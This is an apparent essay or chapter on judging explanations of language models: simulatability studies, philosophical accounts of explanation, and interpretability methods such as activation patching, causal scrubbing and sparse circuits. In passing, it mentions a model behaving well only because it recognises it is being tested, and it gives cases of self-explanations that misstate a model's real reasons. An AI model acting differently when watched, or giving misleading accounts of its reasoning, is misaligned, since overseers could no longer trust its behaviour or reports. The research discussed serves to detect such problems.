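Observers can often predict a model well without any explanation. If someone predicts 60% of a model's answers correctly without an explanation and 72% with one, reporting only the 72% would credit the explanation with predictions the observer could already make. The explanation added 12 percentage points out of a possible 40, or 30% of the possible gain.

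Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call this fraction the normalised simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An NSG of 1 means the explanation made predictions perfect, 0 means it didn't help, and a negative value means it made them worse. The division puts easy and hard tasks on the same scale, but it makes the results for easy tasks noisy. If the observer starts at 95% accuracy, one extra correct prediction in every hundred counts as a fifth of the possible gain.

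Perfect prediction may also be impossible, because many language models give different answers when asked the same question twice. Mayne and colleagues questioned two models repeatedly and calculated how well an ideal observer would do by always predicting the model's most common answer. That observer would reach an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma-3-27B, while the real explanations reached 35.6% and 34.9%. Randomness therefore accounts for some, but less than half, of what the explanations missed.

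### Where self-explanations help

The main experiment in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* covers 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model read short descriptions from seven datasets, then made and explained a yes-or-no decision about each one, such as whether a patient had heart disease or whether an employee was about to resign. Five other models then tried to predict the original model's decision about a similar case that differed in at most two respects. The 7,000 pairs of cases came from real data, which avoided the risk of inventing medically implausible patients.

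Every model's explanations raised the observers' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11% to 37% of the possible gain. The benefit depended heavily on the subject, averaging 43% of the possible gain for diabetes and only 6% for moral dilemmas in which a car must hit someone.

One of those dilemmas shows how an explanation can mislead. GPT-5.2 had to choose between carrying on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to carry on and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would on principle not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Anyone who had believed the explanation would have predicted that it would carry on again. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when all five observers make the wrong prediction after reading it. This happened in about 6% to 9% of cases for the larger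 models and up to 15% for the smallest. The measure is a little harsh, since some of those observers might have been wrong without the explanation too.

People seem to benefit much less. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. The volunteers saw the model's answer to one question, like "Do all birds fly?", and predicted its answer to an altered version, like "Do some birds fly?" They predicted first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

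Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 5% of the possible gain. With 700 predictions in each condition, that is roughly fifteen more correct answers, which could easily be luck. But their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of that increase may come from seeing the question a second time. Even so, an explanation that makes people much more confident but barely more accurate could be worse than no explanation, especially in a hospital.

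The volunteers' notes help explain the small gain. Explanations helped when they included a criterion that also applied to the new question. One volunteer read that the National School Lunch Program offers free or cheaper lunches to eligible students, and worked out how GPT-4 would answer a question about guaranteed lunches. Explanations did not help when the new question changed a condition that wasn't in the explanation. Sometimes they misled volunteers. After reading a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs, one volunteer decided that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and abandoned a correct prediction.

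Hong and Roth gave the same task to two language models, and the gains were far larger. The weaker model's accuracy rose by about 30 points and the stronger one's by about 15. The stronger model had less room to improve because it already predicted GPT-4 and the other models fairly well without help. The researchers recorded how often the two models guessed, so the models may have been able to decline, and some of the gain could come from guessing more often.

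The evidence here suggests that language models would be poor substitutes for volunteers in these experiments. On the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

### Learning about the task instead of the model

A gain in accuracy doesn't show that the observer has learned anything about the particular model, because the explanation may just contain useful facts about the subject.

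Hong and Roth's other paper, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, has the clearest evidence of this. They used 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages, with both questions in a pair drawn from the same passage. Three fairly small models (Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) answered the questions, and GPT-5-mini tried to predict their exact answers. The type of explanation made a big difference:

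| What GPT-5-mini received | Change in exact predictions, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | +18.4 to +24.0 |
| The sentence that most influenced the answer | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| A short justification written after the answer | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| The same kind of evidence, rewritten more fluently by a language model | +1.7 to +2.4 |
| The single word or word fragment that most influenced the answer | −1.1 to +0.6 |

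To find out where the benefit of the reasoning came from, Hong and Roth gave GPT-5-mini one model's reasoning and asked it to predict a different model's answers. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models by an average of 18.2 points, so about three-quarters of the benefit was not specific to Llama. In one case, the reasoning included a clue that any careful reader could have found in the passage, which mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. GPT-5-mini then correctly predicted that the model would decline to say when the Eastern office was founded.

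This probably also explains why step-by-step reasoning did no better than short justifications in the experiment with general-knowledge questions, where the two produced almost equal average gains for both language models acting as observers. Reasoning about a passage is likely to quote text that also bears on the next question about it, but the general-knowledge questions had no passage to quote.

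Mayne and colleagues checked for the same problem by replacing each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The observers did slightly better with the originals. For the GPT-5 family, the self-explanations produced 35.9% of the possible gain, compared with 31.7% for the substitutes. The difference ranged from 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points across the five families. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

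The difference seems real, but the substitutes provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. The remaining tenth could also arise without the model having any access to how it reached the particular answer. A model that tends to give a lot of weight to age will probably mention age when it explains any decision, its own or another model's, so its explanations would predict its own behaviour better than another model's explanations would.

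### Observers who ignore the explanation

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) suspected in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that language models often ignore the explanation and solve the task themselves. In their experiments, an observer studied examples of a text classifier's decisions, with or without explanations, and then predicted its decisions on new texts. The researchers chose the new texts so that the classifier labeled half of them correctly. An observer who always gave the correct label would therefore score 50%.

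Some observers received only a description of the task and the names of the classes, without any explanations or examples of the classifier's decisions. They still scored above 70% on several datasets. At most 50 of those points can come from texts that the classifier got right. The other 20 must come from texts it got wrong, so the observers must have made at least 40% of the same mistakes. Apparently, texts that mislead one model often mislead another in the same way.

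Adding explanations made little difference to the scores of three of the four observers and tended to lower the score of the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B. The content of the explanations also hardly seemed to matter. In a task about the biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, two methods with different explanations both scored 71.2%. One associated dentists with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry", while the other offered only academic terms, such as "Professor" and "Faculty", as signs that someone was not a dentist.

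An earlier study had tried to prevent this shortcut by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1". Poché and colleagues found that the labels created a new shortcut. They tested a fake explanation that revealed only which label stood for which class. It beat every real method of its type, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked.

Their observers were small models, with up to 15 billion parameters, and did not reason before answering. More capable observers might make better use of explanations, although Hong and Roth's results suggest that they would also need them less. Explanations helped most when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. The researchers therefore recommend using tasks that observers can't solve from general knowledge and including more of the classifier's mistakes. They also want every experiment to include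 a fake explanation that leaks the labels, as a baseline for real methods.

### When the explanations stop helping

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used much messier material. They searched real chatbot conversations for unexpected behaviour, then edited the prompts to find its cause. One user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain some code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). Gemma wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, but the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, and in 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

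An observer read the original conversation and had to predict whether such an edit would change the behaviour substantially. The researchers knew the answer because they had run the edited prompt many times. They counted an edit as effective if it changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it changed it by 15 or less.

The researchers tested self-explanations from Qwen3-8B and the larger Qwen3.5-397B, with five observers ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The models' ordinary explanations did not help the observers. The researchers then trained the models to give explanations like those from the investigations, with specific causes and experiments to support them. These helped the weakest observers but hurt the strongest.

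Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to explanations that were confident, specific and often wrong. An unreliable explanation can still help a weak observer, which may otherwise be guessing, but a strong observer can often work out the answer from the conversation and loses accuracy when it relies on the explanation instead.

Tools for reading activations did no better. Opus 4.8 predicted how prompt edits would affect Gemma with an AUC of 0.814 from the conversation alone. With a sparse autoencoder it scored 0.812, and with two newer tools that describe activations in words it scored 0.810 and 0.808. Another observer, Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with one of the newer tools. That tool's output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour, but explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the effective edits. The observers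 were not allowed to experiment on the model with these tools, because that would have come close to running the test whose result they had to predict.

These results may seem to conflict with *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* because the two tasks are very different. A patient in a table has about ten listed characteristics, so an explanation that mentions age and blood pressure rules out most of the others. In a long conversation, almost any phrase could be the cause of the model's behaviour. The researchers also chose surprising behaviours, whose causes are presumably hard to guess.

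Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 attempts, and its written reasoning included the point that the show was a big hit. The show was also first on the list. When the researchers moved it to the end, Qwen picked it only 4 times in 30. Someone who believed the explanation about popularity would have predicted no change.

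How much explanations help also depends on the observer. Mayne and colleagues used five observers that were not among the strongest available, and they accept that better ones might start from a higher baseline. Explanations would then add less, as happened with Hong and Roth's stronger observer.

The two papers also seem to disagree about self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 23,944 examples of whether edits had changed Qwen's behaviour. Afterwards, Llama could predict Qwen as well as Qwen could predict itself, and the result held when they reversed the roles. But the outsiders in the earlier experiment had no such training. A model may start with a small advantage in explaining itself, and an outsider may be able to make up for it with enough data. Karvonen and colleagues suggest other possibilities, including that the effect is fragile.

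### Hempel and the flagpole

An explanation that passes all these tests and helps people predict the model may still not be faithful, meaning that it may not match the model's real reasons. Hong and Roth note that such an explanation can be a story made up afterwards. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, likewise treats faithfulness and usefulness as separate qualities that need separate tests. Mayne and colleagues are less cautious and treat predictive value as a measure of faithfulness.

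Philosophers of science had a similar argument decades earlier. In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) proposed what became known as the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means roughly "involving laws"). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, an explanation in this model is a valid argument from true premises to the fact being explained, and at least one premise that the argument needs is a law of nature. For example, we can derive the position of Mars on some date from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and their current positions and velocities.

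The same derivation works as a prediction if the date is in the future. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, describes both explanation and prediction as deductions from general laws and particular facts. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Gustav Hempel (1905—1997)*, the only difference is the practical one of whether we already accept the conclusion, as in explanation, or are trying to establish it, as in prediction. On this view, explaining an event means showing that we should have expected it.

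Even Hempel didn't think that every successful prediction came with an explanation. He gave the example that all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald. If this is true, learning that someone is on the board lets you predict that he is bald, but it doesn't explain why he is. Hempel excluded such cases by requiring that an explanation include a law, though he never found a satisfactory way to say what makes something a law. A test of simulatability has no such requirement, so the fact about the school board would score as well as one of Newton's laws.

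The flagpole is a harder case because it does involve a law. A vertical pole 10 metres high stands in the sun, which is 45 degrees above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so we can work out that the shadow is 10 metres long, and this is a good explanation of its length. But we can also start from the shadow. In general,

height of pole = length of shadow × tan(angle of sun)

and tan 45° is 1, so the pole must be 10 metres high. This second argument is just as valid, and it uses the same law. It predicts the height of the pole perfectly, but nobody would say that the pole is 10 metres high because of its shadow. To explain the height, we would have to talk about whoever built it.

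The usual diagnosis is that Hempel's account left out causes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* notes that the account covers only logical form and omits any physical connection between a fact and what explains it. The pole causes the shadow by blocking the light, and the shadow has no effect on the pole.

### A perfect copy of the classifier

The imagined copy that gives every film from the two hospitals the same score as the pneumonia classifier is an even simpler counterexample. As an aid to prediction, it would have an NSG of 1, the highest possible. But knowing that another network gave a film the same high score doesn't explain why the classifier did.

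The original classifier predicts its own behaviour equally well. Karvonen and colleagues admit that doing well on their test isn't useful on its own, since anyone with access to the model could just run the edited prompt. They intend the test as practice for questions whose answers nobody can check, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested.

Defenders of prediction can reply that matching outputs on familiar films is too easy, and that an explanation should also predict what happens when conditions change. This is a good reply to the flagpole case. Sawing a metre off the pole shortens the shadow, but shining a lamp on the shadow removes it without changing the pole's height. Anyone who thought the shadow determined the height would get the second case wrong.

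Testing explanations on altered films also counts against many copies of the model. Many parts of a film reveal which hospital it came from, so the original might rely on the token while a copy relies on something at the edge of the image. The two would agree on every ordinary film, because the two clues always occur together. If someone painted over the token, the original's score might change while the copy's stayed the same. The copy would then have predicted the original's score incorrectly, while the statement "the model relies on the token" would have correctly predicted the change.

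The copy also wouldn't help predict the effects of retraining, because running it only reproduces the current classifier's scores. An engineer who knows that the classifier uses the hospital as a shortcut can predict that balancing the pneumonia cases between the hospitals will weaken that shortcut, as Zech and colleagues showed.

Engineers can also train a copy on changed inputs, which weakens this defence. They could add films with the token painted over, films with inverted colours and films from Indiana. Each addition would remove some of the copy's errors, and a copy that matched the original on every possible image would pass any test that changed only the image.

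Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama to predict how edits would affect Qwen, then tested it on the kind of changed conditions that the defenders recommend. Llama did about as well as Opus 4.8, but it answered only "Yes" or "No", so its answers didn't explain why Qwen behaved as it did.

Even a perfect copy can't be relied on to predict the effects of changes inside the original. Two networks can produce the same outputs through different steps, so the copy may have nothing that corresponds to a particular activation in the original's fortieth layer. In that case, researchers can't use the copy to predict how setting that activation to zero would affect the score. An explanation of what the activation does might let them predict the effect, but it would have to be right about the causes inside the network as well as the outputs.

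## Explanations that name causes inside the network

Many researchers think the causes inside the network are the most important thing for an explanation to get right. They have borrowed from philosophy a test for causes and an account of what it takes to show how something works.

### Causes and mechanisms

According to the philosopher James Woodward, X causes Y, roughly, if changing X while holding Y's other causes fixed would change Y. This is why sawing a metre off the flagpole tests whether its height is a cause of its shadow's length.

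Neural networks suit this test unusually well. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) point out that a network is a closed system in which researchers can observe and change everything. Unlike a doctor, who can't rerun a patient's life without the cigarettes, an engineer can rerun the X-ray classifier with one activation changed and everything else the same.

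Woodward's test can show that a component matters without showing what it does. Philosophers called the new mechanists also want to know the steps by which the component produces its effect. Two of them, William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen, call this "explaining why by explaining how". Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* applies their method to neural networks. Researchers divide a behaviour into smaller tasks and look for the parts of the network that perform each one. Ideally, they then put those parts together in their own model and check whether it behaves like the network.

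Rabiza's example is a study by a team at OpenAI of how an image classifier called InceptionV1 detects curves. The team sorted the neurons in five of its layers into families and traced the connections between them. Neurons that respond to simple edges feed into neurons that respond to lines, which feed into neurons that respond to curves. The team then built the same algorithm from scratch in a new network. A working reconstruction shows that the algorithm can detect curves, but the evidence that InceptionV1 uses it has to come from the tracing.

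### Information that the network never uses

A probe can't supply that kind of evidence. Suppose one unit in the X-ray classifier has an activation of 1 for every Mount Sinai film and 0 for every NIH film, but all its outgoing weights are zero. A probe could predict the hospital perfectly from this unit, yet the unit can't affect any score.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions that a pattern of activations must meet to count as representing a property, such as the hospital:

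- Information: the activations carry information about the property, so a probe could learn to read it.
- Use: the network uses this information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

The idle unit meets the condition about information but not the one about use. Researchers can test for use by removing the information and seeing whether performance falls. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also propose an experiment to test the condition about misrepresentation. In the X-ray case, a researcher would copy the relevant activations from a Mount Sinai film into the network while it processes an NIH film. If those activations represent the hospital, the network should treat the NIH film as though it came from Mount Sinai and give it a higher pneumonia score.

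Philosophers disagree about whether the possibility of error belongs on the list. Harding includes it because representation should explain a system's successes and misrepresentation should explain its failures. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects this reasoning because a mostly inaccurate representation can still produce reliable success within a particular task. That objection may be right, but the experiment is still useful. A predictable mistake about the hospital is evidence of what the activation stands for, whereas removing an activation can lower performance simply by damaging the network.

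### Ablation and patching

Ablation is the simplest way to test whether a network uses a component, but researchers must choose a replacement for the activation they remove. The usual options are zero, the component's average activation, or its activation on another input chosen at random (resampling).

The choice of replacement value can change the result. Suppose a unit's activation always lies between 9 and 11, and the next layer needs a number close to 10 but isn't affected by the variation. Setting the activation to zero would ruin the output, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the unit carries important information. Using the average, 10, would do no harm here. But if another unit is 1 for one hospital and 0 for the other, its average is a fraction that no film produces, and nobody knows how the rest of the network will respond to it.

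*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues for resampling, which replaces a component's activation with its activation on a random input. Researchers who call a component unimportant usually mean that it carries no information relevant to the behaviour, not that the network would work without it. The resampled activation has the usual properties of that component's activations but no connection to the correct answer for the current input. If the output stays the same, the component's information probably wasn't needed.

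In activation patching, researchers choose the other input deliberately. For example, they might use two films that differ only in the metal token, and copy one component's activation from the film with the token to the film without it. If the score rises by almost as much as it does when they add the token itself, most of the token's effect passes through that component. This locates the effect but doesn't show what the component computes. To explain that, researchers need a hypothesis about the algorithm, and the hypothesis has to predict the result of each patch.

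### A network that adds three numbers

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that takes three numbers, a, b and c, and outputs their sum. They hypothesize that it computes a + b, stores the result, and then adds c. On the input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. The researchers also run it on (4, 5, 6), record the activations where they think it stores a + b, and insert them into the run on (1, 2, 3). If the hypothesis is right, the inserted activations represent 4 + 5 = 9, and the network should add the 3 from the original input and output 12.

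This is an interchange intervention. In general, inserting the state from (a′, b′, c′) into a run on (a, b, c) replaces only the stored sum. The third number is still c, so the output should be

a′ + b′ + c

With single digits, there are 1,000 possible inputs and so a million ordered pairs to test. If the prediction holds for all of them, and a similar test succeeds for the place that holds c, then the hypothesised algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. This means the algorithm is a simpler causal model in which changing any variable has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

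Another network might compute a + (b + c). It would give the same answer to every sum, so nobody could tell the two apart by their outputs. Interchange interventions can, but not with the numbers above. If the patched location held b + c, the network would compute 1 + 5 + 6, which is also 12. This happens because each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 more than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so replacing any two of them adds 6. An input such as (3, 6, 8) avoids the problem:

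| What the patched location holds | Output after inserting the state from (4, 5, 6) | Output after inserting the state from (3, 6, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 12 |
| b + c | 12 | 15 |
| a + c | 12 | 13 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 17 |

A location that held a and b separately would also pass the test for a + b, because replacing both numbers changes the output in the same way as replacing their sum. Researchers can check for this by trying to replace a alone. If they succeed, the network hasn't yet added the two numbers at that location. Researchers can therefore determine the order of addition only in layers where the separate numbers are no longer available.

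### Interchange tests on trained networks

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ran this experiment on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They trained it further until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10 without mistakes. Up to layer 4, they could replace each number separately, so the model hadn't added anything yet. By layer 11, they could replace only the total. The hypothesis that a layer holds the total passed perfectly at every layer, even the early ones, for the reason just given.

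In the layers in between, each of the three possible partial sums fitted only partly. The best fit was a + b, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right and can't see c when it processes b. Pîslar and colleagues ask what we should make of a hypothesis that correctly predicts the results of 70% of interventions. It might be mostly right, or it might be a completely misleading account of what the network does.

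Their solution is to let the explanation vary with the input, so the network may add a and b first for some inputs and do something else for others. They measure the scope of such an explanation by the share of inputs to which it assigns some internal structure. In a second experiment, on logic problems with 64 possible inputs, each single hypothesis they compared explained at most half of the inputs with perfect accuracy, while one combination explained 75% and another 88%. This is an improvement, but the researchers assign inputs to hypotheses by looking at which interventions succeed. I would be more impressed if they could predict which inputs belong to which hypothesis.

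Geiger and colleagues had earlier tested a language model called BERT on a harder task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". BERT got 88% of the test examples right, and the researchers suspected that it compared matching phrases, such as "baker" and "angry baker", and then combined the results. They tested a million ordered pairs of examples at each location they considered. For almost every type of phrase, they found a location where the hypothesis held on a substantial subset of the examples. The subsets were much smaller in an older kind of network that got only 46% of the test examples right.

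They also trained probes at the same locations. The probes found information about the comparison between phrases at nearly every location, but the interventions succeeded at only a few. So BERT probably didn't use most of the information the probes found, at least not in the way the hypothesis proposed.

A failed test is harder to interpret because researchers have to guess where the network stores each quantity. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that a wrong guess can make them miss a real structure.

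### Behavioural and explanatory faithfulness

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two ways an explanation can be faithful to a model. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's, which means that the states it gives for each layer should closely match the activations there over a given set of inputs. In the addition example, both (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) are behaviourally faithful to any network that adds correctly, but at most one of them matches the steps of a particular network.

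They base this definition on the bolder claim that neural networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract. On one reading, this is true of every network but not very interesting. The X-ray classifier goes through a definite series of steps, and a printout of all of them would be perfectly faithful, but as we have already seen, anyone reading it would learn little.

The more interesting reading is that the network contains a short explanation in terms that people can grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue for this from the fact that training data come from a world full of regularities. A network that does well on new data must have picked up some of them, and a regularity is by definition something that a shorter description can capture. The network that learned modular addition supports this argument. But the argument shows only that the network has some structure, which could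 be far too complicated for anyone to follow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on collections of unreliable shortcuts. They also say that interpretability can't succeed unless most of what matters in a network's behaviour is understandable to humans, but they don't argue that it is.

They also hold that the best explanation depends on the reader's concepts and purposes. An engineer making a crude adjustment needs less precision than one who has to guarantee that a system is safe. If they are right, the network alone doesn't determine which explanation is best. There may also be more than one right explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes many incompatible explanations that all pass strict causal tests.

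The definition of explanatory faithfulness does not require the bolder claim, only that the network has steps that a description can get right or wrong. Researchers have to find out for each behaviour whether a short description of those steps is accurate. In the GPT-2 model that does addition, no single simple description was accurate for the middle layers.

### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention usually tests one part of a hypothesis at a time. Redwood Research developed causal scrubbing to test the whole hypothesis at once and give it a single score. The researchers replace every activation that the hypothesis implies can be changed without affecting performance, then measure how well the network still performs.

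Suppose a network takes three numbers and reports whether at least one of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, a later component combines the results, and component C is irrelevant. On the input (5, 6, 7), the answer is yes. Scrubbing might then go as follows:

1. Choose another input with the same answer, such as (8, 0, 4). Here the first number passes the check and the second fails.
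2. Take A's activation from any input whose first number passes, such as (9, 7, 1).
3. Take B's activation from any input whose second number fails, such as (2, 1, 5).
4. Take C's activation from any input at all.
5. Run the rest of the network on this mixture. If the hypothesis is right, the answer should still be yes.

The full procedure starts at the output and works backwards through every path in the network. For instance, if A ignores the second and third numbers under the hypothesis, the procedure also replaces those numbers before they reach A. It repeats everything many times with different random choices.

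Redwood Research tried this on a small network that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. A score of 100% means the scrubbed network performs as well as the original, and 0% means it does no better than if the correct answers had been shuffled. A hypothesis about which three attention heads matter, with details of how two of them work, scored 88%. Adding details of how the third head works lowered the score to 72%. This drop would be expected if those details are slightly wrong, because a more specific hypothesis permits more replacements. Testing the most detailed version involved mixing activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run.

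They also tested a popular account of induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated sequence. If "AB" appeared earlier in the text and the text now ends in "A", these heads help the model predict "B". The simple version scored 35%. The score rose to 86% when the researchers allowed for several other routes by which information could reach the heads.

A false hypothesis can still pass this test. If two properties always occur together in the data, scrubbing can't show which one a component detects. That would be a serious problem for the X-ray classifier, where the token and other marks at the edge of the film both reveal the hospital. A hypothesis can also score too well if it leaves out components that work against the behaviour it describes.

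It isn't clear what the scores mean either. A few months after the work came out, one of the researchers wrote that their biggest regret was thinking they knew how to interpret these numbers. An explanation that scores 50% might be mostly right but missing some minor factors, or it might be basically wrong.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

In 2022, Kevin Wang, Arthur Conmy, Alexandre Variengien and others published what became the best-known circuit in a language model. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. Roughly, some attention heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, others make later heads attend less to that name, and those later heads copy the remaining name.

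To test the circuit, the researchers replaced everything outside it with average activations and checked that GPT-2 still preferred the right name. They took the averages over similar sentences, which makes the test easier to pass. The averages preserve whatever those sentences share, such as the need for a name at the end, so the circuit doesn't have to account for it.

The circuit is also large for such a simple behaviour. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, notes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that it contains over two dozen entire attention heads, each with 64 channels. GPT-2 small has 144 heads in total. The explanation also doesn't cover the MLP layers, which consist of ordinary neurons and alternate with the attention layers.

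Other circuits from this period contained unnecessary parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tests whether six published circuits preserved the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour was confined to the circuit, and whether each circuit was as small as possible. In two of the six, removing 20% of the connections had little effect on how well the circuit imitated the model.

### Networks that compensate for damage

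The GPT-2 circuit also revealed a problem with ablation. When the researchers switched off the heads that copy the name, other heads that normally contribute little began to copy it instead, an effect called self-repair. Someone who ablated only the main heads and saw a small effect might have concluded that those heads were unimportant, even though they did most of the copying before the ablation.

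Philosophers illustrate this problem with a backup assassin. If the first assassin's shot kills the victim, it causes the death, even though the backup would have fired if the first had missed. Woodward's test can handle such cases because it holds other causes fixed. In a network, researchers can do this by freezing the backup heads at their ordinary activations while ablating the main ones. But they have to know which heads are backups, and freezing them puts the network in a state it would never reach by itself.

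Self-repair may also help explain why so few diagnoses changed when Muhumuza and Kalenzi switched off a head in their chest X-ray model. Other parts of the network may have taken over the head's work only because it was switched off.

GPT-2 small also has "negative" heads, which reduce the probability of the name that the circuit promotes. A reader of Gao's post said that self-repair and negative heads had made them less optimistic that people can give robust answers about what a network is doing, even without demanding proof.

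### OpenAI's sparse circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained networks to have small circuits, instead of looking for such circuits in an ordinary network. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. They trained the models to predict Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark.

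For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of components that could still perform the task with every other component fixed at its average activation. The averages came from all the training data, not just examples of the task, so this was a harder test than the one for the GPT-2 circuit. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well.

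The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes (neurons, channels and the points where they read or write information) and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second, which the model uses to produce the matching closing mark.

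The algorithm searched for circuits that could do the task alone, so it isn't surprising that the ones it found could. The reverse test is more informative. When the researchers ablated the circuit and left the rest of the network intact, performance on the task collapsed, so self-repair evidently didn't compensate for the loss.

The best evidence comes from a circuit that decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. According to the researchers, the model detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the preceding text, and writes two closing brackets if the average is high enough. This method is unreliable in two predictable ways. A very long nested list should dilute the average, and an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should raise it. Both caused the expected errors when tested. The long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, which suggests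 that those models use a similar method. The explanation of the model's internal causes had correctly predicted mistakes that nobody had yet seen, which most of the explanations in the prediction experiments did not do.

Even so, the results are limited. Gao and colleagues chose three tasks to analyse by hand because their circuits looked simple, and each took about a day. Their account of the bracket circuit leaves out 59 components with 1,217 connections between them and the rest of the network. They also say that ablation with averages is an imperfect test and that full confidence would require some version of causal scrubbing.

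Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and the researchers had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They don't expect to build or fully interpret a leading model this way. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people can make sense of a substantial fraction of the remaining weights one at a time, far more than in dense models. This is encouraging, but the finding is about models that researchers designed to be readable.

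To help explain existing models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one and used "bridges" to translate between their activations at each layer. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the bridges to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark after a double one. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect. The researchers call these results preliminary.

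### A score of precisely zero

Gao writes in his post that the strongest metrics researchers can devise "give a score of precisely zero for all extant interp techniques", so researchers have to use weaker ones to make progress. He doesn't name the metrics. Redwood Research's scores of 72% and 86% were well above zero, but they were for narrow behaviours in very small models.

Gao finds this encouraging, because the field is still far from the top of its own scale, so researchers can use that scale to measure progress for a long time. He thinks researchers should value rigour more and keep moving to stricter tests. He admits this creates an incentive problem, since new work judged by a stricter test looks no more impressive than the old.

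Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, drew the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. In a later review, Shlegeris wrote that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy, and that it probably couldn't be done. When the team applied causal scrubbing to the indirect-object circuit, the results were mediocre. Redwood Research gave up interpretability research a few months after publishing the method, and Shlegeris was glad that it had.

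The sparse circuits came later and are much simpler than anything Shlegeris was judging, but they don't refute the prediction, because the models are still small and the tasks easy. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may do complex things in ways that no simple description can capture.

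## When several explanations fit the same evidence

In the network that adds three numbers, the result of a single interchange intervention could support a + b, b + c and a + c equally well. An explanation can therefore pass a test without being the only one that fits the evidence.

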